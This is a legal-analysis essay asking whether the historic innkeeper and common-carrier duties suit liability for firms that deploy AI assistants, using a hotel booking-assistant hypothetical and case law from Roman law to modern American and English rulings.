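# Innkeeper and Common-Carrier Duties as a Model for Liability over AI Assistants

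## Duties of care and the firms that deploy AI assistants

The common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that adopted its system, places duties on innkeepers, who lodge travellers, and common carriers, who carry people or goods for the public. For centuries courts have held these businesses to stricter rules than most others, originally because travellers had little choice but to trust them. AI assistants deal with customers on a firm's behalf, for example by answering questions about refunds, booking rooms and explaining loans. Many of these customers cannot check the answers, and some are in distress, in debt or ill.

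The main question is whether innkeeper and common-carrier duties suit firms that deploy AI assistants. A further question is how each possible rule would change what those firms, and the companies that train the models, spend on alignment work. Alignment work is the training, testing and monitoring meant to make an assistant act as intended and not deceive or harm people.

### A booking that goes wrong

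Suppose a hotel chain puts a booking assistant on its website. A woman who uses a wheelchair asks whether a particular room has step-free access. The assistant says it does, and she books it, but two steps lead up to the door.

The hotel chain is the deployer, the firm that offers the assistant to its customers. The developer, which trained the underlying model, is often a different company that the guest has never dealt with. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a market in which firms that sell AI agents mostly use models from outside providers or adapt open-source ones. So at least two companies could have prevented the mistake. The hotel decides which room records the assistant can read and whether a clerk checks its answers about access. The developer's training affects whether the model tends to say yes when it has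 no information.

Customers also differ in how much say they have over the use of AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that an AI system is involved in the treatment. The hotel guest falls somewhere between, because she probably knows she is typing to a machine but had no part in setting it up.

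She might arrive late at night, see the steps, and pay for a taxi and a more expensive room elsewhere. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning lost money with no injury to a person or damage to property. If she instead tries the steps with a companion's help, falls and breaks her wrist, she has suffered physical harm.

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law imposes a duty to guard against economic loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. His example is an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a consumer. Unless judges develop the law further, he argues, negligence doctrine leaves the consumer with nobody to sue. Most writing on AI liability concerns bodily injury, though Herbosch points out that only a small fraction of AI applications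 involve it. An innkeeper's duties protect guests' persons and belongings, while a booking or billing assistant that errs will more often cost people money, and this difference already makes the comparison with inns difficult.

### From ordinary care to strict liability

Negligence law requires ordinary care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. The best-known statement of this standard, from the 1932 British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, is that people must take "reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions" that they can foresee would be likely to injure their neighbour (quoted in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, 2024). According to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury. The paper also lists ways an AI system's supplier might breach that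 duty, including errors the developer could have detected, an inadequate or outdated knowledge base, and poor warnings.

The guest with the broken wrist would look for lapses of that kind, such as a failure to test the assistant on questions about access, room records with no entry for steps, or earlier complaints that the hotel ignored. The hotel can answer that it tested the assistant as a reasonable hotel would, that the error was rare and unforeseeable, and that she saw the steps and went ahead. Showing that other hotels take the same precautions would help its case but would not settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case in which the court found that a tugboat's owner had failed to take due care because the tug had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly went without one.

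The standard of ordinary care for a machine is unsettled. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the law on human agents, who must show the care and competence normal for agents in similar circumstances, with more expected of those who have special skills. Under that rule, a more capable assistant would face a higher standard. The drawback is that well-funded developers might avoid building specialised assistants in order to escape the higher standard.

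If the guest has lost only money, her most likely claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs, is negligent misrepresentation. She must prove that the hotel carelessly gave her false information, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she lost money as a result. The hotel will reply that relying on the assistant was unreasonable because a notice told her to confirm access by telephone. Counsel, the magazine of the English bar, notes that people who give advice or information under a contract already owe a duty of care in tort as well as their contractual duties, and asks whether judges would extend that duty to chatbot providers. A claim in contract may be simpler because she need not prove carelessness, but she must show that the assistant's words were a promise by the hotel.

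Heightened care is a stricter standard, such as the "highest degree of care" that carriers traditionally owe their passengers. The guest must still prove fault, but a smaller lapse is enough. Showing that its testing was as good as its competitors' no longer helps the hotel much. The hotel has to explain why it did not take some further practicable precaution, such as having the assistant pass every question about disabled access to a clerk. Some courts no longer accept the standard even for carriers. CLM, an association of insurance-claims and litigation managers, cites *First Transit v. Chernikoff*, in which the court held that modern technology and safety regulation had removed much of the original reason for the standard. The court also thought that varying the level of care with the circumstances of each accident invited confusion.

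A special relationship changes what the duty covers more than how careful the firm must be. Generally, nobody has to rescue a stranger from a danger that someone else created. *Framing your premises case as a "special relationship"* (Morris, 2017) describes a Californian exception under which a party with some control over the welfare of a particularly vulnerable and dependent person may have to take active steps to protect that person. The relationship between an innkeeper and a guest is one example.

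The difference would matter if an outside travel site had wrongly described the room as step-free and the guest later mentioned her wheelchair to the hotel's own assistant while asking about breakfast. The hotel would not have created her false belief, so under the general rule it could argue that it had no duty to correct it. If a special relationship existed, she would need to prove only that the harm was foreseeable and that the hotel failed to take a reasonable step, here a one-line warning, that would have prevented it. Morris, who writes for plaintiffs' lawyers, reads a 2014 Californian decision about a child as requiring hotels to anticipate whatever makes their premises more dangerous for particular guests, and he includes disabled adults. The hotel might answer that it took reasonable steps, or that she was still a visitor to a website and not yet a guest. Carriers have also disputed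 when the relationship begins, and CLM quotes a ruling that it had begun by the time a passenger was boarding.

Despite this special relationship, an innkeeper "is not an insurer" of anyone's safety, according to vLex's *Section 13.49 Duties* (2016), which relies on Missouri cases. VLex's companion *Section 13.50 Innkeeper's Duty With Respect to Premises* (2016) lists what an injured guest must show: a dangerous condition, an innkeeper who knew or should have known of it, a failure to make a repair that ordinary care required, and a resulting injury. The innkeeper must make the repair, even after warning guests of the danger. If a court applied that rule to AI assistants, a hotel would have to spend money on correcting its assistant's answers, even if a notice beneath the chat window said they might contain errors.

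Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), which criticises proposals to apply it to every AI harm, gives dynamite users, lion tamers and the makers of faulty chainsaws as familiar examples. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had exercised all reasonable care in design and distribution. Under such a rule, the guest would have to prove that the answer was false and that it led to her fall. The hotel could not use its testing records as a defence, but it could still dispute the cause or argue that the rule does not apply to it or to this kind of harm.

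That last argument could defeat the claim for the taxi fare. American strict liability for defective products covers injury but not economic loss, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*. It is also unclear whether an assistant is a product. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers today.

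Some scholars would choose the liability rule by the type of loss. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. For financial and legal AI, it proposes a heightened duty of care for advice and strict liability for failures of execution. It would not make the firm bear every loss, because much of the remaining risk in financial advice is market risk, which no adviser controls and no insurer can cover. The hotel's error looks more like a failure of execution, since whether there are steps does not depend on the market.

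### Answering for someone else's conduct

These standards concern how much a defendant must do. Other rules decide whose conduct counts as the defendant's.

If a clerk had misinformed the guest, the hotel would face vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for wrongs that its staff commit in their work. The guest would have to prove that the clerk was careless, but the hotel could not escape liability by showing that it had trained the clerk well. This rule is hard to apply to an AI assistant, which is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual and normative difficulties in treating a model's behaviour as if it were a tort. Gabison and Xian are more open to the idea. They suggest that negligence with possible vicarious liability may suit increasingly autonomous agents, though the result would depend on how much control the firm exercises,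 because a firm is not normally vicariously liable for an independent contractor.

They also describe two claims based on the firm's own fault: negligent selection, where the firm chose an agent without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision, where it failed to monitor or control the agent. A hotel facing these claims can defend itself with evidence of its alignment work, such as tests and monitoring logs. Under vicarious liability, testing and monitoring save the hotel money only if they reduce the assistant's mistakes.

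Apparent authority binds a firm to its representative's promises when the firm's own conduct led someone to reasonably believe that the representative had power to make them. The guest would point to the hotel's name above the chat window and the payment button below it. The hotel might show that it had told her clearly, before she paid, that only its staff could confirm access.

The autonomy defence is the argument that a firm is not responsible because its AI acted on its own. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a developer, deployer or user can rely on it in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*. California has passed a statute that bars defendants from raising it, as Ramakrishnan notes, although claimants there must still prove the rest of their case. Several other states are considering bills that would make companies liable for financial losses from misleading customer-service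 bots, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*.

### Why compare an assistant with an inn

The comparison has no founding text, and few writers make it directly. The closest is Cursi (2026), an essay in Italian by a professor of Roman law, published in *IA*. She rejects the popular comparison of intelligent machines to Roman slaves and looks for the roots of liability for other people's acts partly in the Roman action against shipmasters, innkeepers and stable keepers. To protect customers, that action made the owner of the business pay for theft or damage by his own staff, but not by outsiders. Roman jurists presumed that he had chosen or supervised his staff badly, and did not let him prove otherwise. Applied to the hotel, such a presumption would work like strict liability, although it would nominally be based on fault.

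Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, uses therapists rather than innkeepers or carriers as her model. In many American states, therapists must act to protect people whom a patient threatens. She would place a narrow version of this duty on AI companies, but worries that a broad one would tempt them to stop monitoring conversations, because a company unaware of a threat might have no duty to act. Driverless taxi companies need no analogy to carriers because they already carry passengers. Waymo (2024) told California's regulator that it operates its driverless taxis under a permit as a charter-party carrier. Steven M. Sweat, a lawyer who represents injured people and so has an interest in this reading, writes that state law may treat such a company as a common carrier that owes riders the highest duty of care.

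Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), describe tort law's long movement from many separate rules toward one standard of care. A special rule for AI assistants would go against that trend, but they favour different rules for AI depending on the setting and the harm.

The case for borrowing from inns and carriers rests partly on the idea that customers cannot protect themselves. Morris observes that a hotel guest has no chance to inspect the room beforehand and usually lacks the expertise to do it well. Similarly, a customer who asks a hotel's AI assistant about the entrance cannot see the doorstep. Logue adds that health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for a customer's exposure to AI products, so customers save nothing by demanding safer ones. The case also assumes that the firm controls the service and can therefore prevent mistakes at lower cost than anyone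 else. With AI assistants, the hotel and the developer each have only part of that control, since the hotel cannot retrain the model and the developer has never seen the room.

Liability is also meant to lead firms to spend on prevention. A hotel that must pay for every fall saves money by buying any safety check that costs less than the falls it prevents. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) describes this as the mainstream theory, on which firms that bear the full cost of injuries adopt reasonably safe practices. He objects that the theory biases the analysis toward strict liability. Ramakrishnan worries instead that the prospect of being sued can discourage developers from investigating poorly understood risks and disclosing what they find. Such investigation is a large part of alignment work.

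## How innkeepers and carriers came to owe more than ordinary care

The strict duties of innkeepers and carriers began in cases about stolen luggage. Judges gave several reasons for these duties over the centuries, some of which fit the cases much better than others. Courts relaxed the rule when passengers were harmed rather than goods, but many tightened it again when a carrier's own staff attacked a passenger.

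### The Roman edict

A Roman praetor, the magistrate who announced which lawsuits he would allow, promised to allow suits against ship masters, innkeepers and stable keepers who failed to return property they had received for safekeeping. The jurist Ulpian, whose commentary survives in the emperor Justinian's sixth-century Digest, argued that this edict was needed because people often have to trust such businesses with their belongings. Without it, he wrote, innkeepers could conspire with thieves against their guests, and he claimed that some still did. He argued that the rule was not harsh, since an innkeeper could always refuse to take someone in.

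Another jurist, Pomponius, wondered why the praetor had issued the edict, since customers could already sue under ordinary contracts. He concluded that the praetor wanted to curb dishonesty in these trades. Under a contract of hire, a business was liable only for negligence, and if it had looked after the goods for free, it was liable only for fraud. Under the edict, it was liable even when it had done nothing wrong, including when another guest or passenger stole the goods. Labeo, an earlier jurist, would have excused losses from shipwreck or pirates, and the same exception applied to irresistible force at an inn. The action for staff wrongdoing that Cursi discusses was separate and carried double damages.

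Roman businesses could also contract out of the rule. A shipowner was not liable for damage if he warned passengers to look after their own property and they agreed. The law professor Bogen (1996), in *The Innkeeper's Tale*, explains that an innkeeper could do the same if the guest agreed before entering, and then owed only ordinary care. The innkeeper could turn away anyone who refused, so a traveller arriving late at night had little bargaining power.

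### Strict liability at English inns

English courts adopted a similar rule in the fourteenth century. Bogen starts with a claim William Beaubek brought in the London mayor's court in 1345. Beaubek had rented a room from John of Waltham, who gave him a key and promised that his goods would be safe there. While Beaubek was out, someone took his strongbox. Waltham said he suspected the inn's brewer and advised Beaubek to keep quiet, and then, according to Beaubek, he chased the brewer away. The verdict was that Waltham's employees had taken the goods, so the court may have held him liable only as their master. But Beaubek had argued more broadly that every innkeeper must answer for guests' goods, and a book of model pleadings soon repeated that argument without mentioning staff.

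The royal courts went further in 1367. Thomas of Navenby, an official carrying nine pounds of the king's money, stopped at an inn in Huntingdon, where the manager gave him a room with a lock. Thieves broke in during the night and took the money and Thomas's own goods. The manager pleaded that he had not been negligent, and the owner pleaded that he had been out of town. The court rejected both pleas, but Chief Justice Knyvet refused to have the two men arrested to make them pay. He compared them to the inhabitants of a district, who had to compensate robbery victims under a statute of 1285 if they failed to catch the robber. He said both groups "are charged by law and not for fault".

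Bogen links the rule to fear of crime after the Black Death. England had about twice as many homicides from 1349 to 1369 as from 1320 to 1340, although its population had fallen. An innkeeper could give a thief a duplicate key, tell him which guest had money, or lodge him in the victim's room by claiming the inn was full. Bogen disagrees with the historian Robert Palmer, who suggested that the rule arose because inns lost business after the plague and let their standards drop. Judges responded to poor work in other trades by making tradesmen liable for negligence, so Bogen argues that falling standards cannot explain why innkeepers faced a stricter rule.

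The innkeeper was in the best position to stop a thief, whoever the thief was, and Bogen reasons that stricter liability made innkeepers more likely to take precautions. This is a plausible inference about incentives, but he does not cite records of innkeepers who fitted better locks or chose their staff more carefully after 1367.

Calye's Case (1584) became the leading authority on innkeepers' liability. A guest had asked for his horse to go out to pasture, and a thief took it from the field. The English court ruled that the innkeeper did not have to pay, as Judge Tenney quoted in the American case *Shaw v Berry* (1850). The innkeeper was responsible for property inside the inn, and this horse was outside it at the guest's own request. He would have been liable if he had put the horse out to pasture on his own initiative. The judges also said that an innkeeper had to pay for goods stolen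 from a guest's room, even if the guest held the key and had never handed the goods over, unless the thief was the guest's own servant or companion. The rule did not cover injuries to guests, so someone beaten at the inn could not claim under it.

The exception for the guest's own companions depended on who had chosen them. In a 1444 case, an innkeeper claimed that the guest's friends had taken the goods. The court said the innkeeper would not be liable if the guest had invited them into the room, but would be if the innkeeper had forced the guest to share with them.

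English innkeepers also tried the Roman way of avoiding liability, arguing for much of the century after Navenby's case that guests had agreed to bear the risk. In White's Case (1558), an innkeeper told a traveller that the inn was full, but the traveller insisted on squeezing in with the other guests. The court held that the traveller bore his own loss, but added that he could have sued if the innkeeper's reason for refusing him had been false. It is unclear whether the judges meant a claim for the refusal or for the lost goods. On either reading, Bogen argues, innkeepers had to accept travellers whenever they had room, so they could not require a waiver in exchange for a bed. To pay out less, they therefore had to prevent more thefts.

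### Carriers and Chief Justice Holt

Carriers came to owe much the same duty in a different way. Early English law made anyone looking after someone else's goods liable if they were stolen, even if he was unpaid and had not been careless. The original reason was procedural. Only the person holding the goods could sue the thief, so the owner had to recover from that person. Southcote's Case (1601) confirmed the rule long after owners had gained the right to sue thieves themselves.

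The exception for public enemies, meaning hostile foreign forces, also dates from this older scheme. In a medieval case about escaped prisoners, judges thought a jailer should pay if English rebels had freed them, because he could sue the rebels, but not if a foreign army had, because he could not sue it.

In Morse v Slue (1671–72), robbers took goods from a ship lying in the Thames. The master had posted the usual guard, but Chief Justice Hale held him liable because the usual number of men was too few if they could not protect the cargo. John Holt, the lawyer for the owner of the goods, argued that merchants had to trust the master. Holt later became Chief Justice and gave the law of carriers its classic form.

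Holt's first major attempt failed. In *Lane v Sir Robert Cotton and Sir Thomas Frankland* (1701), a man had posted eight Exchequer bills, a kind of government note, from London to Worcester, and someone in the post office opened the letter and took them. The sender sued the two joint postmasters general and lost by three judges to one. Judge Gould reasoned that the post existed to send letters quickly, not to guarantee their security. He also thought the clerk who received the letter was the king's officer because he was paid from royal revenue, even though the defendants had appointed him and could dismiss him. The sender could still sue whoever was personally at fault, but that helped little when the thief was unknown. Holt dissented, arguing that people who took up a public employment had to serve the public and answer for losses in that service, as innkeepers and carriers did.

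Two years later Holt restated the whole subject in a case that did not involve a common carrier. The defendant in *Coggs v Bernard* (1703) had agreed to move a cask of brandy from one cellar to another and carelessly broke it. According to the report reprinted as *Coggs v Bernard ER 234*, the defence objected that he was not to be paid. The court held him liable because he had accepted the owner's trust and then been careless. Holt then classified everyone who holds other people's goods. Most of them, he said, owed only some degree of care, but people who carried goods for pay as a public employment had to answer for every loss except those caused by acts of God or the king's enemies. He explained that customers had to trust carriers, who without this rule could conspire with thieves and ruin them without being found out.

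Forward v Pittard (1785) tested how far a carrier's liability went. A carrier had stored a consignment of hops overnight, and a fire that started about a hundred yards away spread and destroyed them. Both sides agreed that he had not been negligent. Lord Mansfield still held him liable, describing a carrier as "in the nature of an insurer". He defined an act of God as something that could not happen through human intervention, such as a lightning strike, and this fire did not qualify because somebody had presumably lit it.

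American courts followed him. The judges in *Backhouse v Sneed* accepted that a carrier insures against every accident caused by human means, however irresistible. They cited an English case in which a shipowner had to pay because a rat had gnawed through the caulking of a sound ship and let in water. An Illinois court later held a carrier liable for goods that burned in the Great Chicago Fire. Carriers were still not liable if the sender had caused the loss.

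### What the owner had to prove

An owner suing a carrier needed to show only that he had given the carrier the goods and that they had not arrived. A guest suing an innkeeper had to prove that the defendant kept a common inn, that the guest was staying there, and that he had lost goods he had brought inside. In *Clute v. Wiggins*, thieves had broken into an inn's outbuilding and taken bags of grain from a guest's sleigh. The building seemed reasonably secure, but the court held the innkeeper liable and said the guest did not have to prove negligence.

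A court can relieve a customer of the burden of proving carelessness either by presuming that the business was careless and letting it prove otherwise, or by imposing strict liability. A presumption gives a carrier reason to keep witnesses and records that show how careful it was, but under strict liability its money is better spent on avoiding losses.

Lord Mansfield clearly chose strict liability for carriers. The rule for innkeepers was less certain, and the Supreme Court of New Hampshire found in 1856 that the authorities disagreed. The treatise writer Joseph Story had read Calye's Case as creating only a presumption, because the judges had said an innkeeper was not liable without some default by him or his servants. In medieval pleadings, though, "default" often meant only that the goods were gone. Navenby's claim alleged negligence, which the innkeeper denied, and Navenby won.

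### Testing the reasons

Holt's fear of collusion had some basis in fact. Ulpian had voiced the same suspicion, and Beaubek more or less accused his innkeeper of helping the thief escape. Bogen mentions an innkeeper and his wife who were accused as early as 1229 of conspiring with robbers. A guest who woke to find his money gone had almost no way to prove such a plot.

But collusion is a poor explanation of the whole rule. Carriers were liable for theft at least a century before Holt gave this reason, on grounds unrelated to collusion. Collusion also cannot explain why they had to pay for damage from fires and rats, since a carrier gains nothing when a customer's hops burn. The court in *Metcalf v. Hess* made the same point about the death of a guest's animal. It declined to apply the strictest rule because an innkeeper might have stolen missing goods but had no motive to kill the animal.

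A milder rule could also have dealt with secret theft. In *Clark v. M'Donald* (1827), the judge felt bound by the strict rule but admitted that he had "never been able to discover the good sense of the reasoning". He thought a carrier should have to explain why goods failed to arrive, but should not be liable if he could fully account for the loss. That would address most of Holt's worry, because a thieving carrier would struggle to prove his innocence, though one who was good at inventing evidence might still escape liability.

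Lord Mansfield's version of the argument is stronger. He wanted to prevent collusion, and also litigation over "circumstances impossible to be unravelled". On this view the courts should not investigate the carrier's conduct, because the carrier and his staff are usually the only witnesses and the inquiry will often go wrong. A fixed rule sometimes makes a blameless carrier pay, as it did in Forward v Pittard itself, where the facts were clear, but the carrier can build that cost into his charges.

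Judges also relied on the carrier's public calling. The court in *Backhouse v Sneed* thought that customers who had to trust a public carrier should have all possible security, and Judge Gaston said that the law imposed the strict rule to advance trade. Evans explained in *Swiddler vs. Hilliard and Brooks* that someone who carried goods on a single occasion owed only ordinary diligence. Bogen thinks this distinction makes economic sense. A regular business can spread its losses across many customers, while a householder who occasionally lets a room probably cannot, and might stop doing so if the law made him an insurer.

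Public calling identifies who was liable, but it doesn't fully explain why the liability was so strict. A common farrier, who shod horses for the public, had to serve anyone who asked and to work skilfully, but he was not an insurer of the horse. By the late nineteenth century, grain elevators and safe-deposit vaults also held the public's property for payment, and courts did not treat them as insurers either.

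Another popular explanation is that travellers had nowhere else to go. The American scholar Bruce Wyman argued in 1903 that medieval inns had a virtual monopoly. Bogen disagrees, pointing out that English judges who conferred about inns in 1624 discussed how to prevent there being too many. A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Even where there were several inns, a stranger had no good way to learn which innkeeper was honest. Ulpian similarly noted that ship masters' customers often had neither the time nor the opportunity to find out whom they were dealing with.

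Control is the reason that best fits the details of the inn cases. An innkeeper was liable if he had chosen the pasture or the roommate, but not if the guest had. Control fits the carrier cases less well, since no carrier controls a fire in a neighbour's building. Still, the carrier decides where the goods are kept overnight, and their owner is usually miles away. The goods cases as a whole mostly involve a customer who gives up control of something valuable and cannot find out afterwards what happened to it.

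### Passengers and the highest care

A carrier has less control over passengers than over parcels. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in Boyce v. Anderson (1829), in which a slaveholder sued over four enslaved people who had drowned through the mismanagement of a boat. The Court reasoned that although the law treated these people as property, they could think and move for themselves, and a carrier could not stow them like packages. It therefore refused to apply the goods rule and held the carrier liable only for ordinary neglect.

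Other travellers received more protection. Stokes v. Saltonstall (1839) concerned a stagecoach that overturned and injured a passenger's wife. The Supreme Court approved the trial judge's instruction that a carrier does not guarantee passengers' safety but must provide a competent driver and carry them safely "as far as human care and foresight can go". The accident itself was evidence of negligence, so the coach owner had to show that his driver had been skilful and careful. The Court also held that a passenger who jumped out could still recover if the driver's carelessness had given her good reason to fear a crash. In 1831, a Massachusetts court had similarly required a coach owner to prove that his coach had been sound after a wheel came off on a level road.

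This was, in effect, the compromise that the judge in *Clark v. M'Donald* had wanted for goods. The passenger did not have to discover what had gone wrong with the coach, but a carrier who could show that he had taken every practicable precaution did not have to pay. Holt's main worry, that goods could be stolen secretly, hardly applied to passengers, and an injured passenger can often say what happened.

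The English case of Readhead v Midland Railway (1869) shows the limit of a carrier's duty of highest care. A railway carriage left the track when the metal tyre of one of its wheels broke, injuring a passenger. The tyre contained an air bubble from its manufacture that no inspection could have found. The passenger argued that the railway had promised him a safe carriage, but the court held that the railway owed him great vigilance over its equipment and was not liable for a defect that no care or skill could have detected. Judge Blackburn had dissented at an earlier stage of the case because he thought a carrier should bear the risk that its vehicle was not reasonably safe.

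The majority's rule required a railway to use every practicable test for faulty wheels. Blackburn's rule would also have given it some reason to spend money looking for a better test, since it would have paid for the harm caused by flaws that existing tests missed.

### Staff who turn on the customer

A railway or ship employee who mistreats a passenger is the closest historical counterpart to an AI assistant that disobeys its instructions. The law was at first unfavourable to customers. In *Middleton v Fowler and Others*, Holt held that a master was liable for a servant's act only if it fell within the authority the master had given him.

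Later courts held that an employer could be liable even for conduct it had forbidden. In an English case of 1862, a London bus company had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway and caused an accident, and the company had to pay because he was still driving its bus for its benefit. The rule was harder to apply to an employee who attacked someone out of personal spite, since he was no longer doing his job.

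In Goddard v. Grand Trunk Railway (1869), Maine's highest court held a railway responsible for a brakeman's abuse of a passenger. Goddard had given his ticket to the brakeman, who was entitled to collect it. The brakeman came back, loudly denied having received it, called Goddard a liar and threatened to split his head open. The company argued that it had neither authorised nor approved of this behaviour. The court answered that a carrier must treat its passengers respectfully and protect them even from strangers and fellow travellers, so it must certainly protect them from its own staff. On this reasoning, it did not matter whether the brakeman was doing his job. The railway had taken on the duty itself, and it remained responsible when the person it had chosen to perform that duty violated it.

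The company had also kept the brakeman on after learning what he had done, and the court upheld punitive damages, which punish the defendant as well as compensating the victim. Judge Walton wrote that railways would hire better people only once they understood that insolent and reckless staff were unprofitable. This was a prediction, and he had no figures on hiring, but his argument was explicitly about incentives. He also treated dismissing a dangerous employee as a precaution the railway should have taken.

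A US federal appeals court applied the same principle to a cruise line in Doe v. Celebrity Cruises (2004). A passenger said that a ship's waiter had raped her ashore during a scheduled stop in Bermuda. The court held that a carrier is strictly liable when crew members assault passengers during the voyage, including stops in port. She did not have to prove that the cruise line had been careless in hiring or supervising him, and the cruise line could not escape liability by showing that the assault had nothing to do with his job. This is stricter than the ordinary passenger rule in Readhead, under which a carrier that has taken the highest care may avoid paying for a hidden mechanical fault.

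The liability of ordinary employers has since moved somewhat closer to that of carriers. In Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets (2016), the UK Supreme Court held a supermarket liable after an attendant at its petrol station racially abused a customer and then assaulted him, ignoring a manager who tried to stop him. The court reasoned that dealing with customers was the attendant's job and that the attack followed directly from it. The customer still had to establish that connection with the job, which a passenger did not have to do under the rule in Goddard.

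## How courts later limited and extended the special duties

Since the nineteenth century, legislatures have capped what innkeepers and carriers must pay for lost goods, and some courts have stopped holding carriers to the highest degree of care. Other courts have applied parts of the old duties to landlords, amusement parks and ride-hailing companies. The duty to protect customers from dangers the business did not create spread most widely, usually with a standard of ordinary care.

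### Caps on liability for lost goods

By the early nineteenth century, many English carriers had posted notices in their offices limiting what they would pay for lost goods. Courts then had to decide whether each customer had seen and accepted the notice. Under the Carriers Act 1830, carriers by land were no longer liable for gold, watches, banknotes, silk and other listed valuables worth more than ten pounds, unless the sender had declared what the parcel contained and accepted any extra charge. For other goods, a posted notice no longer reduced the carrier's liability, although a carrier could still agree special terms with an individual customer. The Act did not protect a carrier whose servants stole the goods.

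A carrier who did not know that a plain box held banknotes had no reason to lock it up and charged too little to cover the risk. Once the sender declared the contents, the carrier could guard that box more closely than the rest. The wheelchair user who asked the hotel's assistant about step-free access made a similar declaration, since her question showed how much depended on the answer.

The Innkeepers' Liability Act 1863 capped an English innkeeper's liability at thirty pounds for most property. The cap did not apply if the innkeeper or his staff had caused the loss deliberately or through neglect, or if the guest had deposited the property for safekeeping. American states passed similar laws, which commonly protected hotels that provided a safe and told guests about it. Strict liability survived for small losses, but a guest who kept something expensive in his room now had to prove carelessness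 to recover its full value. Innkeepers could again defend against such claims with evidence of good locks and careful hiring.

### Why some courts dropped the highest degree of care

In 1989 a seat that folded up to make room for wheelchairs collapsed under a passenger on a New York bus and injured his back. He could not show that the transit authority knew about the fault, so he relied on a record of repairs to a "Lift Wheelchair" eleven days earlier and argued that a proper inspection would have revealed the fault. The trial judge told the jury that the authority owed the highest degree of care that human prudence and foresight could suggest, and the jury found for the passenger.

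New York's highest court ordered a new trial in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998). Judge Levine explained that courts had adopted the highest-care rule when steam railways were new and dangerous, but public transport had since become at least as safe as private travel. He also thought that ordinary care already took account of both danger and dependence. It required a power company that ran high-voltage lines through a residential neighbourhood, for example, to take precautions that matched the danger, and courts had not needed a special rule to reach that result.

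The old rule also produced odd results in New York, where it covered a defective seat but not bad driving or a broken station platform. Levine added that instructing jurors on the highest care might encourage them to look for fault. Two years earlier, the same court had abolished New York's version of the Goddard rule, so passengers there could no longer hold a carrier liable for every attack by its staff.

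Arizona followed in 2012. A Tucson bus driver had fastened Linda Brown's wheelchair to the floor but not her seatbelt, and when the driver braked sharply, Brown was thrown out of the wheelchair. The bus operator said she had refused the belt. The jury awarded about $187,000 but put 30% of the fault on her. The trial judge had told jurors that negligence meant failing to use reasonable care, and then that any failure to use the highest degree of care was negligence.

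In *Nunez v. Professional Transit Management of Tucson*, Vice Chief Justice Hurwitz found that combination confusing and sent the case back for a new trial. He worried that the instruction came close to making carriers insurers, since a carrier could have avoided almost any accident by doing something differently. The same worry applies to AI assistants, because after a wrong answer a customer's lawyer can nearly always point to one more test the deployer might have run.

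Brown's side argued that passengers entrust their safety to carriers. Hurwitz replied that patients entrust theirs to surgeons, yet the law requires only the care of a reasonable surgeon. This comparison seriously weakens any argument for a stricter rule for AI assistants based on trust alone.

Both courts acknowledged the higher standard's long history. Poorten (2016), in *Common carriers have their day in court*, wrote that it was still prevalent across the United States, four years after he had won *Nunez* for the bus operator. Judges disagree about how much the standard matters. Hurwitz quoted a District of Columbia court that thought carriers owed essentially the same care as everyone else, even when courts referred to the highest degree of care. If so, changing the standard would hardly affect what carriers spend on safety. The *Bethel* court, however, thought the wording might have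 changed the verdict. Neither opinion included evidence about accidents or safety spending under the two standards.

For a company, ordinary care means the care of a prudent company in the same business, not that of an ordinary person. In a 2007 bus case, the New York Court of Appeals quoted a jury instruction that described ordinary care as the care of a reasonably prudent bus company, given the dangers it knew about or should have foreseen. In a case about a hotel's AI assistant, jurors given a similar instruction would ask what a prudent hotel would do if it knew that AI models sometimes produce made-up answers.

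### Landlords, roller coasters and a casino shuttle

*Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970) extended an innkeeper's duty to landlords, who traditionally had no duty to protect tenants from criminals. When Sarah Kline rented her apartment in Washington in 1959, the building had a doorman. By 1966 the doorman was gone, crime in the building had risen, and an intruder attacked and robbed her in a hallway. The federal appeals court compared a modern tenant to a guest at an inn, because only the landlord could secure the entrances and hallways. It required the landlord to take reasonable steps against predictable crime, judged partly by the protection the building had offered when Kline moved in.

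The court said the landlord could pass the cost on through the rent. It also used the landlord's earlier practice as a benchmark, which could matter for AI assistants. If a hotel stopped having clerks check its assistant's answers about disabled access, a court taking this approach would ask whether guests had lost a protection.

California went further in *Gomez v. Superior Court* (2005). A young woman had died of a brain injury after riding the Indiana Jones attraction at Disneyland, and her family blamed the ride's violent movements. A California statute requires anyone who carries people for reward to use the "utmost care", and Disney argued that it sold entertainment rather than transport. The state's supreme court held, by four votes to three, that the operator of such a ride could be a carrier. It said the passenger's reason for travelling did not matter, and that someone strapped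 into a roller coaster depends on the operator's care as a train passenger does. In 2012 the same court refused to treat a bumper-car operator as a carrier, partly because riders steer the cars themselves.

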